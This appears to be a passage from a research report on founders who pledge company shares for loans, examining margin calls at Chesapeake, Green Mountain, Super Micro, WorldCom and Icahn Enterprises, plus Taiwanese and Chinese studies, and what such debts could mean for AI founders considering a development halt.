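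If the rise was entirely a recovery from the selling, the forced sale had lowered the price by about $2 for a day, while the results had lowered it by roughly $24. The sale may have contributed to the stock's fall, as VTDigger says, but only slightly. Investors seem to have liked the board's response less than the sale. The stock fell 3% in after-hours trading on May 8, according to CNNMoney's *Green Mountain chair out after trading violation* (2012).

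The effect of McClendon's forced sale is much harder to isolate because it took place during one of the worst weeks of the financial crisis. Chesapeake's stock fell 54% between September 30 and October 10, while the S&P 500 fell about 23%. The 31-percentage-point difference reflects lower gas prices and tighter credit as well as the forced sale.

Selling nearly 6% of a company in four days must have pushed the price down somewhat. On October 10, the last day of the sale, the stock rose 38% from its low to its close, as one would expect if a large seller had just finished. The rebound could also have been ordinary panic and relief, since the whole market was swinging wildly that day. But at the end of the year the stock was still more than 75% below its July peak, which puts it at about $18.50 or less. Pressure from a forced sale should have faded by then, and lower gas prices better explain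 most of the fall.

These cases suggest that a lender's forced sale may add only modestly to the fall in share price that triggers it, but the founder still has to sell at the lower price.

### What the founders lost besides paper wealth

If the lenders had not acted when the share prices fell, McClendon and Stiller would have been much poorer on paper but would have kept all their shares.

| | McClendon | Stiller |
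|---|---|---|
| Shares sold | 31.5 million | 5 million |
| Part of his holding | 94% | 37% |
| Average price | about $20 | about $25 |
| A later price | $28.40 at the end of September 2009 | about $75 at the end of June 2013 |
| Gain missed by that date | about $250 million | about $250 million |
| Office | stayed chairman and chief executive | lost the chairmanship |

The gains a seller missed depend on the dates chosen. Chesapeake Energy's stock fell to $13.27 in early 2009 before recovering, according to share prices the company published. Green Mountain's stock fell below $20 in the summer of 2012. Anyone who sells at a fair price gives up possible gains but also avoids possible losses, so a forced sale is not necessarily a bad trade.

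Forced sales tend to be bad trades, though, because the founder has to sell when the price is low, and a large sale can push it lower still. The lender keeps the proceeds, up to the amount of the debt, so the founder may have no money to buy the shares back. McClendon told shareholders in June 2009 that he had lost stock he had bought for about $500 million, according to a meeting transcript filed by Chesapeake Energy (2009). By that spring he owned 502,298 shares, and 96,445 of those were held in margin accounts or pledged as collateral for one.

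Stiller probably owed tax as well. If his shares had cost him almost nothing, federal tax at the 2012 rate of 15% would have been about $19 million, which he would have had to pay from other money.

Both men also lost the votes that came with the shares they sold. McClendon's 31.5 million shares would have been about 5% of the votes at Chesapeake's June 2009 meeting. Investors holding 53% of all shares voted there for a proposal to require that directors be elected by a majority of votes, which the board opposed. If McClendon had kept his shares and voted against it, support could have been as low as 48%. The proposal was only a request to the board, but a year earlier the board had dismissed another proposal partly because its supporters held only 45% of all shares.

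Stiller lost his post as chairman after his forced sale, but McClendon kept his. Chesapeake's directors considered McClendon essential and paid him to stay. He remained chairman until 2012, when Chesapeake appointed an independent chairman, and he later agreed to leave the company. Stiller's sale had broken a company rule, and Green Mountain could remove him as chairman without having to find a new chief executive.

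These losses could be especially harmful to a founder who had announced a development halt. If the halt were temporary and the stock recovered when it ended, a founder who had lost the shares to a lender would miss the recovery. Losing votes or office could also end the halt early, because the founder's successor might restart development. Musk has enough votes at SpaceX to keep control after a large forced sale, but a founder with a smaller stake might not.

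### How Charles Liang avoided a forced sale

Charles Liang, the co-founder and chief executive of the server maker Super Micro Computer, met his margin calls by borrowing from a relative. Nasdaq suspended trading in the company's shares in August 2018, and their price fell that October. Two lenders then demanded repayment of loans that Liang had secured with his stock. The company's *Form 10-K* for 2019 reports that he repaid them with about $12.9 million borrowed from Chang Chien-Tsun, the wife of his brother Steve.

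This loan had no collateral and no repayment date, so a further fall in the share price could not lead to another margin call. Interest was 0.80% a month at first and 0.85% after six months, or roughly 10% a year. By November 2019 Liang owed $14.5 million. He and Sara Liu, his wife and co-founder, still held about 7.6 million shares, or 15% of the company. Super Micro later became a major supplier of AI servers, and its stock rose to many times its 2018 price.

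The loan also created a conflict of interest. Super Micro's chief executive now owed millions of dollars to the wife of Steve Liang, whose company, Ablecom, was negotiating prices with Super Micro. Ablecom, a Taiwanese manufacturer, sold Super Micro $137.9 million of products in the 2019 fiscal year and relied on Super Micro for most of its sales. Fortune (2025) included the loan in an account of the two companies' family ties.

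Few founders with billions of dollars of debt could rely on a relative in this way. If Ellison had to repay a $10 billion loan, for example, he would need at least several hundred times as much as Liang, and he could not legally borrow the money from Oracle.

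## Bernard Ebbers's margin calls and the WorldCom fraud

Bernard Ebbers, the chief executive of the US telephone company WorldCom, met his margin calls with his company's money. Between September 2000 and April 2002, WorldCom lent him or paid his banks about $400 million so he could keep his shares. Over the same months, its finance staff held up the share price by falsifying its accounts. A jury convicted Ebbers of fraud in 2005, after prosecutors presented his debts as a motive. The case is good evidence that a leader with pledged shares may hide bad news. But the false accounting began before these margin calls, and Ebbers had other reasons to want good results.

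### What Ebbers borrowed

Ebbers was running a motel when he invested in a small long-distance telephone company in Mississippi in 1983. He became its chief executive two years later and built it into WorldCom by buying other companies, often with WorldCom stock. He also borrowed against his own shares to buy businesses for himself. They included Canada's largest working cattle ranch, about 540,000 acres of timberland, a yacht builder, a rice farm, a trucking company and a minor league hockey team, according to *Report of Investigation*, an inquiry by three new WorldCom directors (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003).

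*Second Interim Report of Dick Thornburgh, Bankruptcy Court Examiner* (Thornburgh, 2003) estimates that on September 6, 2000, Ebbers owned about 19.4 million WorldCom shares, worth $611 million, and had pledged all of them. He owed four lenders at least $440 million, including $310 million to Bank of America. His loan-to-value ratio was therefore about 72%, and he had no more shares to pledge. Ellison, by contrast, has not pledged most of his shares.

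Ebbers's other assets were of little help in meeting margin calls. Bank of America examined the timberland that autumn, concluded that selling it would barely cover the debt already secured on it, and refused to take it as collateral.

### Why the board lent him money

WorldCom's shares peaked at $62 in June 1999 and had fallen to $36.52 by April 14, 2000. On the next trading day, Bank of America made a margin call on Ebbers. The shares kept falling and more calls followed. On September 6, Ebbers told Stiles Kellett, who chaired the board's compensation committee, about his difficulties. That day the committee approved a $10 million bonus and a $50 million loan, without settling the loan's interest rate, repayment date or any security.

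The loan lasted about three weeks. When Ebbers asked for more, Kellett refused, so on September 28 Ebbers sold three million shares to Bank of America through a prepaid forward contract. He received $70.6 million, about 19% less than their market value. After the public learned of the sale, the stock fell $2.25 in a day, to $25.93. Other telephone companies' shares were falling too, but the committee took the drop as a sign that further sales would lower the price. On October 27 it approved another $25 million loan and guaranteed $75 million of Ebbers's debt to Bank of America, which agreed in return to hold off on some margin calls.

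The directors defended the loans mainly by arguing that sales by such a prominent chief executive would hurt an already weak stock. Some also expected the loans to be short-term, or hoped they would let Ebbers concentrate on running the company. In 1994 he had borrowed about $14 million from the company to meet margin calls and repaid it within five months, which probably made the new loans look safer than they were.

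The fear that Ebbers would sell seems exaggerated. His 19.4 million shares were about 0.7% of WorldCom, whereas McClendon's forced sale involved nearly 6% of Chesapeake. Ebbers's banks could have sold all his shares without offering more than the market could absorb. Investors might have correctly taken the sale as a bad sign about WorldCom's prospects.

### How the risk moved to WorldCom's shareholders

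The loans replaced debts Ebbers owed to banks with a debt to WorldCom, without reducing his total debt. The banks held his shares as collateral, but for most of the period WorldCom had no security it could rely on. In November 2000 he promised WorldCom a claim on his shares, but the banks' claims came first. By the middle of that month, the shares were worth about $297 million and he still owed the banks about $376 million, so nothing would have been left for WorldCom.

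WorldCom was also badly placed to make this loan. If the company did badly, Ebbers's shares would lose value and he would be unable to repay, just when WorldCom most needed the cash. If it prospered, he would keep the gains on his shares, while WorldCom would get back only its money plus interest at roughly the lowest rate it paid on its own debts.

The directors kept lending anyway. By April 2002 WorldCom had lent Ebbers $165.4 million directly, paid Bank of America $198.7 million under the guarantee, and deposited $36.5 million to support a bond deal for his old college. With interest, Ebbers owed $408 million. Thornburgh found that Ebbers had spent more than $27 million of the money on his businesses and other personal purposes. In June 2003 more than three-quarters of the debt was likely to remain unpaid after WorldCom completed the agreed asset sales.

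The committee did not collect proper figures on Ebbers's other assets until February 2002. It then received two valuations of his interest in the timberland, $206 million and $286 million, though the book value was less than $31 million. A board that relies on a founder's other wealth, as Oracle's does, needs better figures than WorldCom's committee had.

The rescue turned out badly for Ebbers too. If he had sold all his shares at the market price on September 6, 2000, he could have repaid the $440 million and kept about $170 million before tax. By July 1, 2002, a WorldCom share was worth six cents. McClendon and Stiller missed a recovery because they had to sell, but an early forced sale would have left Ebbers much better off.

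### The loans and the false accounts on one timeline

The fraud mostly concerned line costs, the fees WorldCom paid to use other companies' networks, which were its largest expense. At first, finance staff understated these costs by drawing on reserves set aside for future bills and other purposes. When the reserves ran low, the staff recorded some of the line costs as long-term investments, which kept those costs out of that quarter's expenses.

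The table shows the help Ebbers received alongside the false entries for each quarter. The amounts in the last column come mainly from *United States of America v. Bernard J. Ebbers* (Winter, 2006), the judgment on his appeal.

| Quarter | Ebbers's debts | False accounting |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 1999 | Shares peak at $62 | Staff begin to understate line costs |
| April–June 2000 | Bank of America makes a margin call | Understatement continues |
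| July–September 2000 | $50 million company loan; $70.6 million forward sale | Costs cut by $828 million, revenue raised by $133 million |
| October–December 2000 | Two $25 million loans; guarantee of $75 million, then $100 million | Costs cut by $797 million, revenue raised by $42 million |
| January–March 2001 | Guarantee rises to $150 million plus further payments | Costs cut by $771 million |
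| April–June 2001 | $36 million falls due under the guarantee | Costs cut by $610 million |
| July–September 2001 | $25 million falls due under the guarantee | Costs cut by $700 million |
| October–December 2001 | No new loan or guarantee | Costs cut by $941 million |
| January–March 2002 | $65 million loan; large payments under the guarantee | Costs cut by $818 million |

Staff made the false entries in the weeks after each quarter ended, once they knew how far results had fallen short. They were therefore falsifying the July to September 2000 accounts at about the time two directors went with Ebbers to ask Bank of America for leniency.

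However, WorldCom began understating its line costs when its shares were near their peak, about a year before Bank of America's April 2000 margin call. Beresford and colleagues put the total understatement at just over $7 billion, of which $3.3 billion was in 1999 and 2000. If the $3.3 billion includes the $1.6 billion shown in the table for late 2000, the understatement averaged about $340 million a quarter before July 2000 and about $780 million a quarter afterwards. The average more than doubled once Ebbers was in trouble with his banks, but WorldCom's business was also getting worse. Some of its internet customers could no longer pay their bills, and it was committed to long leases on other companies' lines.

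### The trial and the appeal

Prosecutors argued that Ebbers committed the fraud because a further fall in WorldCom's stock could ruin him. He owed more than $400 million, had pledged every share he owned, and could not quickly sell a ranch or a forest to meet a margin call. In about mid-2001, he told employees at a meeting on line costs that his "lifeblood was in the stock of the company", and that margin calls would wipe him out if the price fell below about $12.

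Scott Sullivan, WorldCom's finance chief, had directed the false entries and pleaded guilty. He testified that Ebbers had refused to warn investors about weak results in the autumn of 2000 and again in January 2001. When Sullivan said WorldCom could meet forecasts for the earlier quarter only by making an improper adjustment, Ebbers replied, "We have to hit our numbers."

Ebbers's main defence was that he did not know about the fraud, and a motive could not prove that he did. He testified that he had never believed WorldCom's reports were false and that Sullivan had not told him about the transfers of line costs. But he admitted attending some of the line cost meetings and throwing away a budget report without reading it. The trial judge told jurors that they could treat deliberately avoiding the truth as knowledge.

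In March 2005 the jury convicted Ebbers on all nine counts, and the judge later sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The jurors had to decide whether he had taken part in the fraud, but they did not have to determine his motive.

On appeal, Ebbers's lawyers argued that three other executives would have helped his case if the government had given them immunity from prosecution, and that prosecutors should have had to prove breaches of specific accounting rules. In July 2006 the court rejected both arguments and upheld the sentence. It added that Ebbers was motivated by his personal finances, not by a misguided wish to protect WorldCom through a temporary downturn. That is a reasonable reading, but the court had to interpret the evidence in the government's favor, and his motive was not one of the main questions before it.

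### Motive and cause

Beresford and colleagues were more cautious than the court. They noted that the largest part of the fraud took place when Ebbers most needed a high share price, but said they had no basis for attributing the fraud to his finances or for ruling them out as a cause. They had been unable to interview Ebbers or Sullivan.

Ebbers had strong reasons to hide bad results even without the loans. He had promised investors double-digit growth, and WorldCom had relied on a rising share price to pay for acquisitions. After regulators blocked its merger with Sprint, a large rival, in 2000, he had to produce that growth from the existing business. The company's bonus plan also rewarded short-term revenue growth. In *Restoring Trust*, Breeden (2003), WorldCom's court-appointed monitor, put the most weight on executive pay, including the loans. He also blamed weak accounting controls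 and directors who deferred to Ebbers.

In 2001 Ebbers broke off merger talks with Verizon, another telephone company, because he worried that it would discover the false entries. Selling WorldCom at a good price might have solved his debt problem, but he could no longer let a buyer examine the books.

Ebbers's debts probably made him less willing to stop the fraud, though they probably did not cause it. WorldCom's loans increased his reluctance because they let him keep his shares, so he still needed to keep the price up. A forced sale in 2000 would have cost him most of his fortune but removed much of that need.

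### The ban on company loans to executives

The U.S. Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law on July 30, 2002, five weeks after WorldCom disclosed the fraud. Section 402 forbids a public company to make, renew or arrange a personal loan to a director or executive officer (Washburn, 2013, *SOX Prohibition on Loans to Officers and Directors*). The law makes limited exceptions for ordinary consumer credit. According to a summary on Mondaq, the ban also applies to non-US public companies, and willful violations can be crimes.

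WorldCom's direct loans to Ebbers would now be illegal. Its guarantee probably would be too, since guaranteeing a bank loan is a way of arranging credit. It is less clear how far a company may go in talking to a founder's bank. Ropes & Gray's *Prohibition on Personal Loans to Executives Under Sarbanes-Oxley* (2002) warned that many questions about the meaning of section 402 were still unanswered. Posner's *Common Sense Comes to SOX 402?* says the SEC's staff then offered almost no guidance for a decade. A cautious company would not do as WorldCom did and send directors to plead with a bank.

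A founder who faces a margin call today therefore has to find help elsewhere or sell, but the board can still use company money in other ways. It could pay a bonus, as WorldCom did in 2000 and Chesapeake did in 2008, when the ban was already in force. It could also have the company buy back shares, including the founder's own. Thornburgh mentions buying Ebbers's shares as one of the options WorldCom's directors never explored. A buyback would have cost WorldCom cash but would not have left it with a bad debt.

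Under the ban, a private company can usually still lend to its founder, as SpaceX did to Musk in 2022. Son can owe SoftBank money, presumably because it is listed in Tokyo. But the ban covers Oracle, Tesla and SpaceX, so before announcing or supporting a halt, Ellison and Musk would have to protect themselves by repaying debt or keeping plenty of unpledged shares.

### Hiding losses and declining to announce a halt

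Ebbers's behavior suggests that a leader who is close to a margin call, with nothing left to pledge, may go to great lengths to avoid releasing bad news. Evidence from Taiwan and China better shows how common this is. Ebbers did not hide all bad news, however. On November 1, 2000, WorldCom cut its growth forecast, and the stock fell 20% that day. Five days earlier, the company had guaranteed $75 million of his debt and Bank of America had agreed to hold off on some margin calls, which may have made the announcement easier for him to accept. A founder planning a halt could also ask lenders for leeway first, but would have to tell them something investors did not yet know.

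In September 2000, Ebbers also asked a company lawyer what would happen if he had a forced sale and WorldCom issued an earnings warning about a week later. Outside lawyers replied that even a forced sale could be a problem if he had important information that the public lacked. He made the forward sale two days after asking. Beresford and colleagues found compelling evidence that he had such information at the time. A founder planning to halt AI development would face the same temptation to sell before the news came out.

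Declining to halt AI development, like hiding losses, protects the share price in the short run, and with it the founder's collateral. But declining to halt is usually legal. Ebbers needed subordinates to falsify the books and risked prison, whereas a founder who decides against a halt can carry on as before, and may sincerely believe that this is best. A much weaker financial motive might therefore sway the decision, and outsiders would find its influence much harder to detect.

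WorldCom's case also differs from a halt to AI development because WorldCom had already lost the money, so an accurate report would only have told investors what their shares were worth. A halt would itself reduce an AI company's expected income. Even a founder with no debts could therefore have good business reasons to oppose it, and it would be hard to show that a founder with loans opposed it because of them.

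The closest parallel to WorldCom would be a founder who hid test results showing that a model was dangerous, because releasing them might force a halt to development. In 2001, after a director questioned a program that used one-off items to raise reported revenue, Ebbers told two executives to leave the program out of the next presentation to the board.

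## Carl Icahn's renegotiated loans, 2023

Perhaps very rich borrowers need not fear margin calls, because their banks would rather change the terms than force a sale. Five banks did this for the investor Carl Icahn in 2023, after the securities he had pledged lost more than 40% of their value in ten weeks. They agreed to stop tying margin calls to the market price, and in return he gave them billions of dollars of extra collateral and promised to repay $500 million within two months. Some of that collateral did not depend on the falling price, but a technology founder might have little collateral of that kind to offer in an AI crash.

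Icahn made his name by buying stakes in companies and pressing them to change. He controls Icahn Enterprises, a listed partnership that owns a range of businesses, including most of the oil refiner CVR Energy. Its securities, called units, trade like shares. Although Icahn is not a technology founder, his case is relevant because, like many founders, he kept most of his wealth in one listed company, borrowed billions against it, and could not have sold a large part of his stake without driving down the price sharply.

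### The short seller's report

On May 2, 2023, Hindenburg Research, a short seller (a firm that profits when a stock falls), accused Icahn Enterprises of paying existing investors with money from new ones. Hindenburg also argued in its report, *Icahn Enterprises*, that the company's units were wildly overpriced. They traded at $50.82, more than three times their net asset value of $15.96, which was the company's own estimate of what its investments were worth per unit after debts.

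Icahn had pledged 181.4 million units, about 60% of his holding. Hindenburg took this number from the company's annual report, so the pledge was already public. It complained that Icahn had not disclosed how much he owed, his loan-to-value ratio or his trigger ratio. It also said that about 85% of his wealth was in the company, which left him little else to offer his lenders.

The units fell 20% that day, their worst day on record, and 19% the next, Fortune (2023) reported. By May 24 they were just below $24. Icahn said Hindenburg only wanted to profit from its bet. Profit was certainly one of its aims, but his lenders had to respond to the price whether or not Hindenburg's criticism was fair.

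Icahn later turned out to owe $3.7 billion. If he owed the same amount in April and the units were his only collateral, his loan-to-value ratio was about 40% before the report. Even with the 21 million units he had added by May 8, the ratio would have been about 76% at $24 a unit. His lenders privately urged him to pledge more as the price fell, according to a Bloomberg article reposted by The Wealth Advisor.

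### The July 2023 agreement

On July 10 Icahn replaced all his loans with one three-year loan from Bank of America, Bank of Montreal, Deutsche Bank, Morgan Stanley and M&T Bank. Icahn's *Schedule 13D* (2023), a form on which major shareholders report their stakes and related contracts to the SEC, lists the required repayments: $500 million by September 1, $87.5 million a quarter from September 2024, and $2.5 billion at the end of the term.

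Icahn pledged 320 million units of Icahn Enterprises, nearly all he owned, and $2 billion he had invested in the private funds it manages. He had to use any distributions (the partnership's version of dividends) on the pledged units, and any proceeds from selling them, to repay the loan or add to the collateral.

The banks in turn agreed to calculate the loan-to-value ratio using the units' net asset value instead of their market price. They could still make a margin call if the company's investments or Icahn's interests in the funds lost enough value, but not if only the unit price fell, even if another short seller's report halved it.

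This concession was less generous than it sounds, because net asset value was much lower than the market price. Fox Business' *Carl Icahn gets breathing room from lenders following short-seller attack* put the total collateral at roughly $6 billion. Subtracting the $2 billion in the funds leaves $4 billion for 320 million units, or $12.50 each, when the units were trading at about $29.

| How the units are valued | Total collateral | Loan-to-value ratio |
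|---|---|---|
| Market price, about $29 | $11.3 billion | 33% |
| Implied by the $6 billion figure, $12.50 | $6 billion | 62% |

The banks do not seem to have based the loan on a price they distrusted. The new trigger ratio is not public, but it must have been above 62%, because otherwise the banks could have made a margin call on the first day.

Investors were relieved, and the units rose about 20% on the day of the announcement, adding more than $1 billion to Icahn's fortune (Daniel, 2023, *Corporate raider Carl Icahn recovers $1 billion in his fortune*). He had also avoided selling investments to meet margin calls. But he had to find $500 million in under eight weeks, and he had hardly any units left to pledge if the loan got into trouble again.

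On August 4, Icahn Enterprises halved its quarterly distribution from $2 to $1 a unit, and the units fell 23% to $25.09. At that price, $3.7 billion would have been about 73% of the value of the 203 million units he had pledged in May. Under the new agreement, the fall could not lead to a margin call. The same terms would protect a founder who wanted to announce a development halt, if lenders agreed to them beforehand.

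### The penalty for undisclosed pledges

Since at least the end of 2018, Icahn had pledged between 51% and 82% of all Icahn Enterprises units to his lenders, but investors did not know this for years. On August 19, 2024, the SEC (2024) charged Icahn and the company with failing to disclose information about the pledges.

Icahn Enterprises should have disclosed the pledges in its annual report but did not do so until February 25, 2022. Icahn himself had loan agreements going back to at least 2005, and Fortune (2024) reported that he did not file the required updates about them until at least July 9, 2023, the day before the new agreement.

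The company agreed to pay $1.5 million and Icahn $500,000. Neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Fines Icahn for Not Disclosing Margin Loans and Pledges* (2024). At an interest rate of 6%, a $3.7 billion loan costs about $600,000 a day, so Icahn's penalty was less than one day's interest. A fine this small would hardly deter another billionaire from hiding a pledge, which is a reason to be a little careful with the pledge counts other companies publish.

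### Icahn's loans since 2023

Icahn has repaid most of the debt, but the value of his collateral has fallen even faster. In August 2025 the lenders extended the loan by two years, to July 2028, and postponed the scheduled payments. According to Icahn Enterprises' annual report for 2025, Icahn repaid about $300 million then and had also pledged some collateral unrelated to the company or its funds.

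| Date | Units pledged | Fund interests pledged | Unit price | Market value of pledged units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 320 million | $2 billion | about $29 | $9.3 billion |
| December 2025 | 549 million | $568 million | $7.55 | $4.1 billion |
| September 2026 (price on November 25) | 659 million | $33 million | $2.57 | $1.7 billion |

The number of pledged units doubled, probably because Icahn took most of his distributions as new units, which he had to pledge or use for repayment. His pledged fund interests fell to almost nothing. He withdrew money from the funds to repay some of his debt, and the funds also lost about 44% in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Carl Icahn’s Fortune Falls to About $1.3 Billion* (2026). The same article puts his remaining personal loans at roughly $1.3 billion.

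If the loan still used the market price, Icahn's ratio would have been about 77% in late November. The company's net asset value was about $3.5 billion at the end of September, according to *Icahn Enterprises Warns It May Not Be Able to Refinance $1.4 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026). His 87% share of that was worth about $3 billion, so the ratio was about 43% by the banks' measure.

Icahn's ratio has probably risen since. CVR Energy, the company's biggest business, announced a $4.2 billion purchase of two refineries on November 2, and its shares have fallen 46% since the end of October (*Icahn Enterprises can't promise it will refinance the $1.4B it owes*, 2026). If Icahn Enterprises' net asset value fell to $2.5 billion, his ratio would be about 60%, and at $2 billion it would be about 75%. The 2023 agreement protected him from a fall in the market price, but not from a fall in the value of the underlying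 businesses. By late November there was no public sign of a margin call.

Like Ebbers, who kept his WorldCom shares, Icahn kept units that have fallen more than 90% in price since the agreement. He had less choice than Ebbers, because he could not have sold enough units in 2023 to repay a $3.7 billion debt.

### Why the banks agreed

The banks could not have sold the units for close to their market price. In May 2023 they held about 203 million pledged units, while everyone other than Icahn and his son Brett owned only about 53 million. A buyer for such a large block would probably have paid no more than net asset value. At $15.96 a unit, that comes to $3.2 billion, or $500 million less than Icahn owed in July. The buyer would not have gained control, because Icahn would have kept about 28% of the units, enough to stop the other investors from removing the general partner, the company he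 owns that runs the partnership.

Deutsche Bank was less patient with Robert Stiller in 2012, probably because his Green Mountain shares were easy to sell and he had few other shares to offer as collateral. A bank has much less reason to negotiate when it can get its money back by selling the shares.

Icahn also had other assets to offer, most importantly his fund interests, because a short seller's report about Icahn Enterprises did not reduce the value of the funds' investments. He paid the banks $500 million in cash as well, or 13.5% of the debt. If Ellison owed $20 billion, the same percentage would be $2.7 billion. Lenders seem to relax terms when they get something in return, as Bank of America did with Ebbers in 2000, after WorldCom guaranteed some of his debt.

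It probably helped that there were only five banks and that they all joined one agreement. Combining the loans and collateral removed much of the risk that one bank would sell its units while the rest were still negotiating, lowering the value of the others' collateral.

Finally, the banks had another way to value the collateral. Icahn Enterprises publishes its net asset value every quarter, and it owns businesses and investments that it could sell separately. Hindenburg believed the figure was 22% too high, but even its lower estimate gave the banks a value to lend against. The banks also had ten weeks to negotiate, partly because Icahn had enough unpledged units to top up his collateral in May.

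### If all AI shares fell together

A fall in all AI shares would weaken several of these conditions at once. A founder's other assets would help only if they kept their value. Much of Ellison's outside wealth, for example, is in companies that also depend on AI. Real estate, cash and government bonds would be worth more to a lender than a stake in another AI company, even if the stake was valued higher before the crash.

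A substitute for the share price would also be hard to find. Oracle and Tesla do not publish a net asset value, and their data centers and factories would be worth much less if the expected demand for AI disappeared. SoftBank does publish one, so Masayoshi Son could ask for terms like Icahn's. Those terms might protect him from a panic among SoftBank's shareholders, but not from a real fall in the value of OpenAI or Arm.

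In a crash, the same number of lenders would find it harder to agree. Son had 19 lenders in 2019, and any with its own collateral could refuse to wait. Large banks may also have lent to several AI companies and their founders, so they might need to reduce their risk across all these loans at once. Even if all of Ellison's lenders agreed to wait, SoftBank's lenders could sell Arm shares, which might push Oracle's price down too.

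The hardest question is whether lenders would still want to avoid a sale. A crash would leave fewer buyers, but each of the three founders has pledged much less of his company than Icahn had. Ellison has pledged almost 14% of Oracle, Son had pledged about 11% of SoftBank by last December, and Musk has pledged at most 6% of Tesla. Their lenders could probably sell the pledged shares over several weeks without losing money on the loans, unless the debts were already close to the value of those shares.

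In the 2008 crash, McClendon's lenders forced him to sell, but Fabisik's figures suggest that most chief executives with pledged shares avoided selling. It is unclear how many persuaded their lenders to relax the terms and how many added collateral.

A bank might wait through a six-month pause if it expected investors to return afterwards. If the halt had no end date, the bank would probably want cash, because waiting would be more like an unsecured bet on the company's future.

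A founder would therefore do better to renegotiate while prices are high. Ellison could offer some of his 745 million unpledged Oracle shares in exchange for a higher trigger ratio or several months to answer a margin call. He could do this before deciding anything about a halt, and the banks would have little reason to refuse. After a crash, the same shares would be worth much less as collateral, and he might need all of them to meet the first margin call.

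## What owners with pledged shares did in Taiwan and China

Ebbers and Icahn were extreme cases. In Taiwan and mainland China, large shareholders pledge their shares so often that researchers can compare hundreds or thousands of companies. Companies whose owners had pledged most of their shares did worse than others when the market crashed. Studies also link pledging to share repurchases, misconduct and lower research spending. But lighter pledging in China often did no visible harm. None of these studies covers an owner deciding whether to halt a company's most valuable work.

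### Why owners who pledge are hard to compare with those who don't

Taiwan has made controlling shareholders disclose their pledges since 1998, according to *The Causes and Consequences of Stock Pledging by Controlling Shareholders* (2020). Companies there must report any change in an insider's pledge within five business days, whereas US companies report pledges once a year. *Shareholder Wealth Consequences of Insider Pledging of Company Stock as Collateral* (Dou, Masulis and Zein, 2019) used these reports to study 840 listed companies from 2003 to 2013. In any given year, insiders at about half of the companies had pledged shares. They seem to have used the borrowed money to buy more of the company's stock in only about 12% of those cases.

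In mainland China, the largest shareholder had pledged shares at 25% of listed companies in 2003 and at 53% in 2015, according to *Share pledges and firm value* (Li, Liu and Scott, 2018). The average pledge was 61% of that shareholder's stake.

The simplest way to judge the effects of pledging is to compare companies with and without it. Both studies use Tobin's Q, which is the market value of a company's shares plus its debts, divided by its assets. A high figure means that investors value the company at much more than the amount shown in its accounts. In Taiwan, Tobin's Q averaged 1.28 at companies with pledges and 1.46 at the others. In China, it averaged 2.70 with pledges and 2.35 without. Pledging seems to reduce a company's value in Taiwan and increase it in China.

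Neither comparison isolates the effect of pledging, because owners who pledge may already differ from those who don't (the selection problem). An owner may borrow because the company is struggling and can't pay dividends, or because it is growing fast and its shares seem too good to sell. The Taiwanese companies with pledges were larger and older than those without, and had more debt and less cash. The Chinese companies with pledges were smaller and growing faster than those without, but also had more debt. Any of these differences could affect a company's value.

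Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing each company with itself in different years, which removes any difference between companies that stays the same over time. But if an owner starts borrowing because the business is getting worse, the decline will still look like an effect of the pledge. Researchers can also match each company that has pledges with a similar one that has none, but only on traits they can measure, such as size and debt, and not on an owner's recklessness or private plans. A better method is to find an outside event, such as a new law, that changed how much owners pledged for reasons unrelated to their companies.

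### Taiwan's 2011 limit on the votes of pledged shares

In 2011 Taiwanese legislators worried that heavy pledging could worsen falls in share prices and leave lenders with large stakes. They changed company law so that directors cannot vote any pledged shares beyond half of the holding they had when elected. For example, a director elected with 100 million shares who pledges 80 million cannot vote 30 million of them. Directors can still borrow as much as before.

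Few people expected the change. The economics ministry and the securities regulator objected to it, and when legislators first debated the proposal on June 8, local media expected it to fail. The legislators passed it on October 25, so owners had little time to reduce their pledges beforehand.

Dou and colleagues examined companies where the controlling shareholder had pledged more than half of their shares at the end of May 2011. At some of these companies, the law put the owner's control at risk because it would leave the second-largest shareholder with more than half as many votes as the owner. The table shows how much different groups reduced their pledges and how Tobin's Q changed compared with similar companies that had no pledges.

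| Who had pledged the shares | Companies | Average part pledged, 2009–2010 | Average part pledged, 2011–2012 | Relative change in Tobin's Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling shareholders above 50% whose control was threatened | 22 | 88% | 63% | +0.13 |
| All controlling shareholders above 50% | 44 | 79% | 63% | +0.06 |
| Managers above 50% at companies with no controlling shareholder | 54 | 83% | 78% | about zero |
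| Controlling shareholders and managers at 50% or below | 131 | about 33% | about 31% | not estimated |

An increase of 0.13 is almost 10% of the average Tobin's Q of 1.37. The increase is relative to the matched companies, since both groups lost value as Taiwanese shares fell sharply in that period. Tobin's Q dropped by about 0.29 at companies where the owner's control was threatened and by about 0.42 at the matched companies. Investors also reacted to the law's passage. In the three days around it, shares in the companies with threatened owners did 2.5 percentage points better than those of the matched companies.

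This is the best evidence from either market that pledging costs other shareholders money, because the owners did not choose the law. But Dou and colleagues could match only 28 of the 44 companies, so a few unusual ones might have produced much of the result.

The law also took away votes as well as reducing pledges, so investors may have been pleased mainly that an owner they distrusted had lost some control. Dou and colleagues reply that most owners reduced their pledges to about 60% of their shares, and so lost the votes on only about a tenth of their holdings. That is a fair answer for the later change in Tobin's Q, but a weaker one for the rise in share prices in October 2011, because investors did not yet know how far the owners would reduce their pledges.

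Investors in Taiwan also disliked new pledges. Dou and colleagues studied 3,352 announcements that an insider had pledged more shares. On average, the company's stock did about 0.5% worse than expected over three days. Some insiders probably pledged more because the price had already fallen and a lender had made a margin call. But the stock also fell after first-time pledges, which cannot be a response to a margin call. At companies with a controlling shareholder, the fall was 0.7% for larger pledges and 0.3% for smaller ones. Fabisik found that US investors also seem to object more to large pledges.

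### Chinese companies that gained from pledging

Li, Liu and Scott found the opposite pattern in mainland China. They compared each of 2,503 companies with itself over time, using data from 2003 to 2015. Tobin's Q was higher in years when the largest shareholder had pledged shares, and in the following year. They suggest that an owner who could lose shares after a margin call has a reason to stop taking money out of the company. This could matter a great deal in China, where the law gives small shareholders relatively weak protection.

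Another possible explanation is that owners may prefer to borrow when the share price is high, because the same shares then secure a larger loan. Tobin's Q would then be high in years with pledges even if pledging did nothing for the company, and comparing the same company across years would not correct for this. The apparent benefit was also limited to companies with relatively low debt. Among companies that had pledges, those with larger ones tended to have a lower Tobin's Q.

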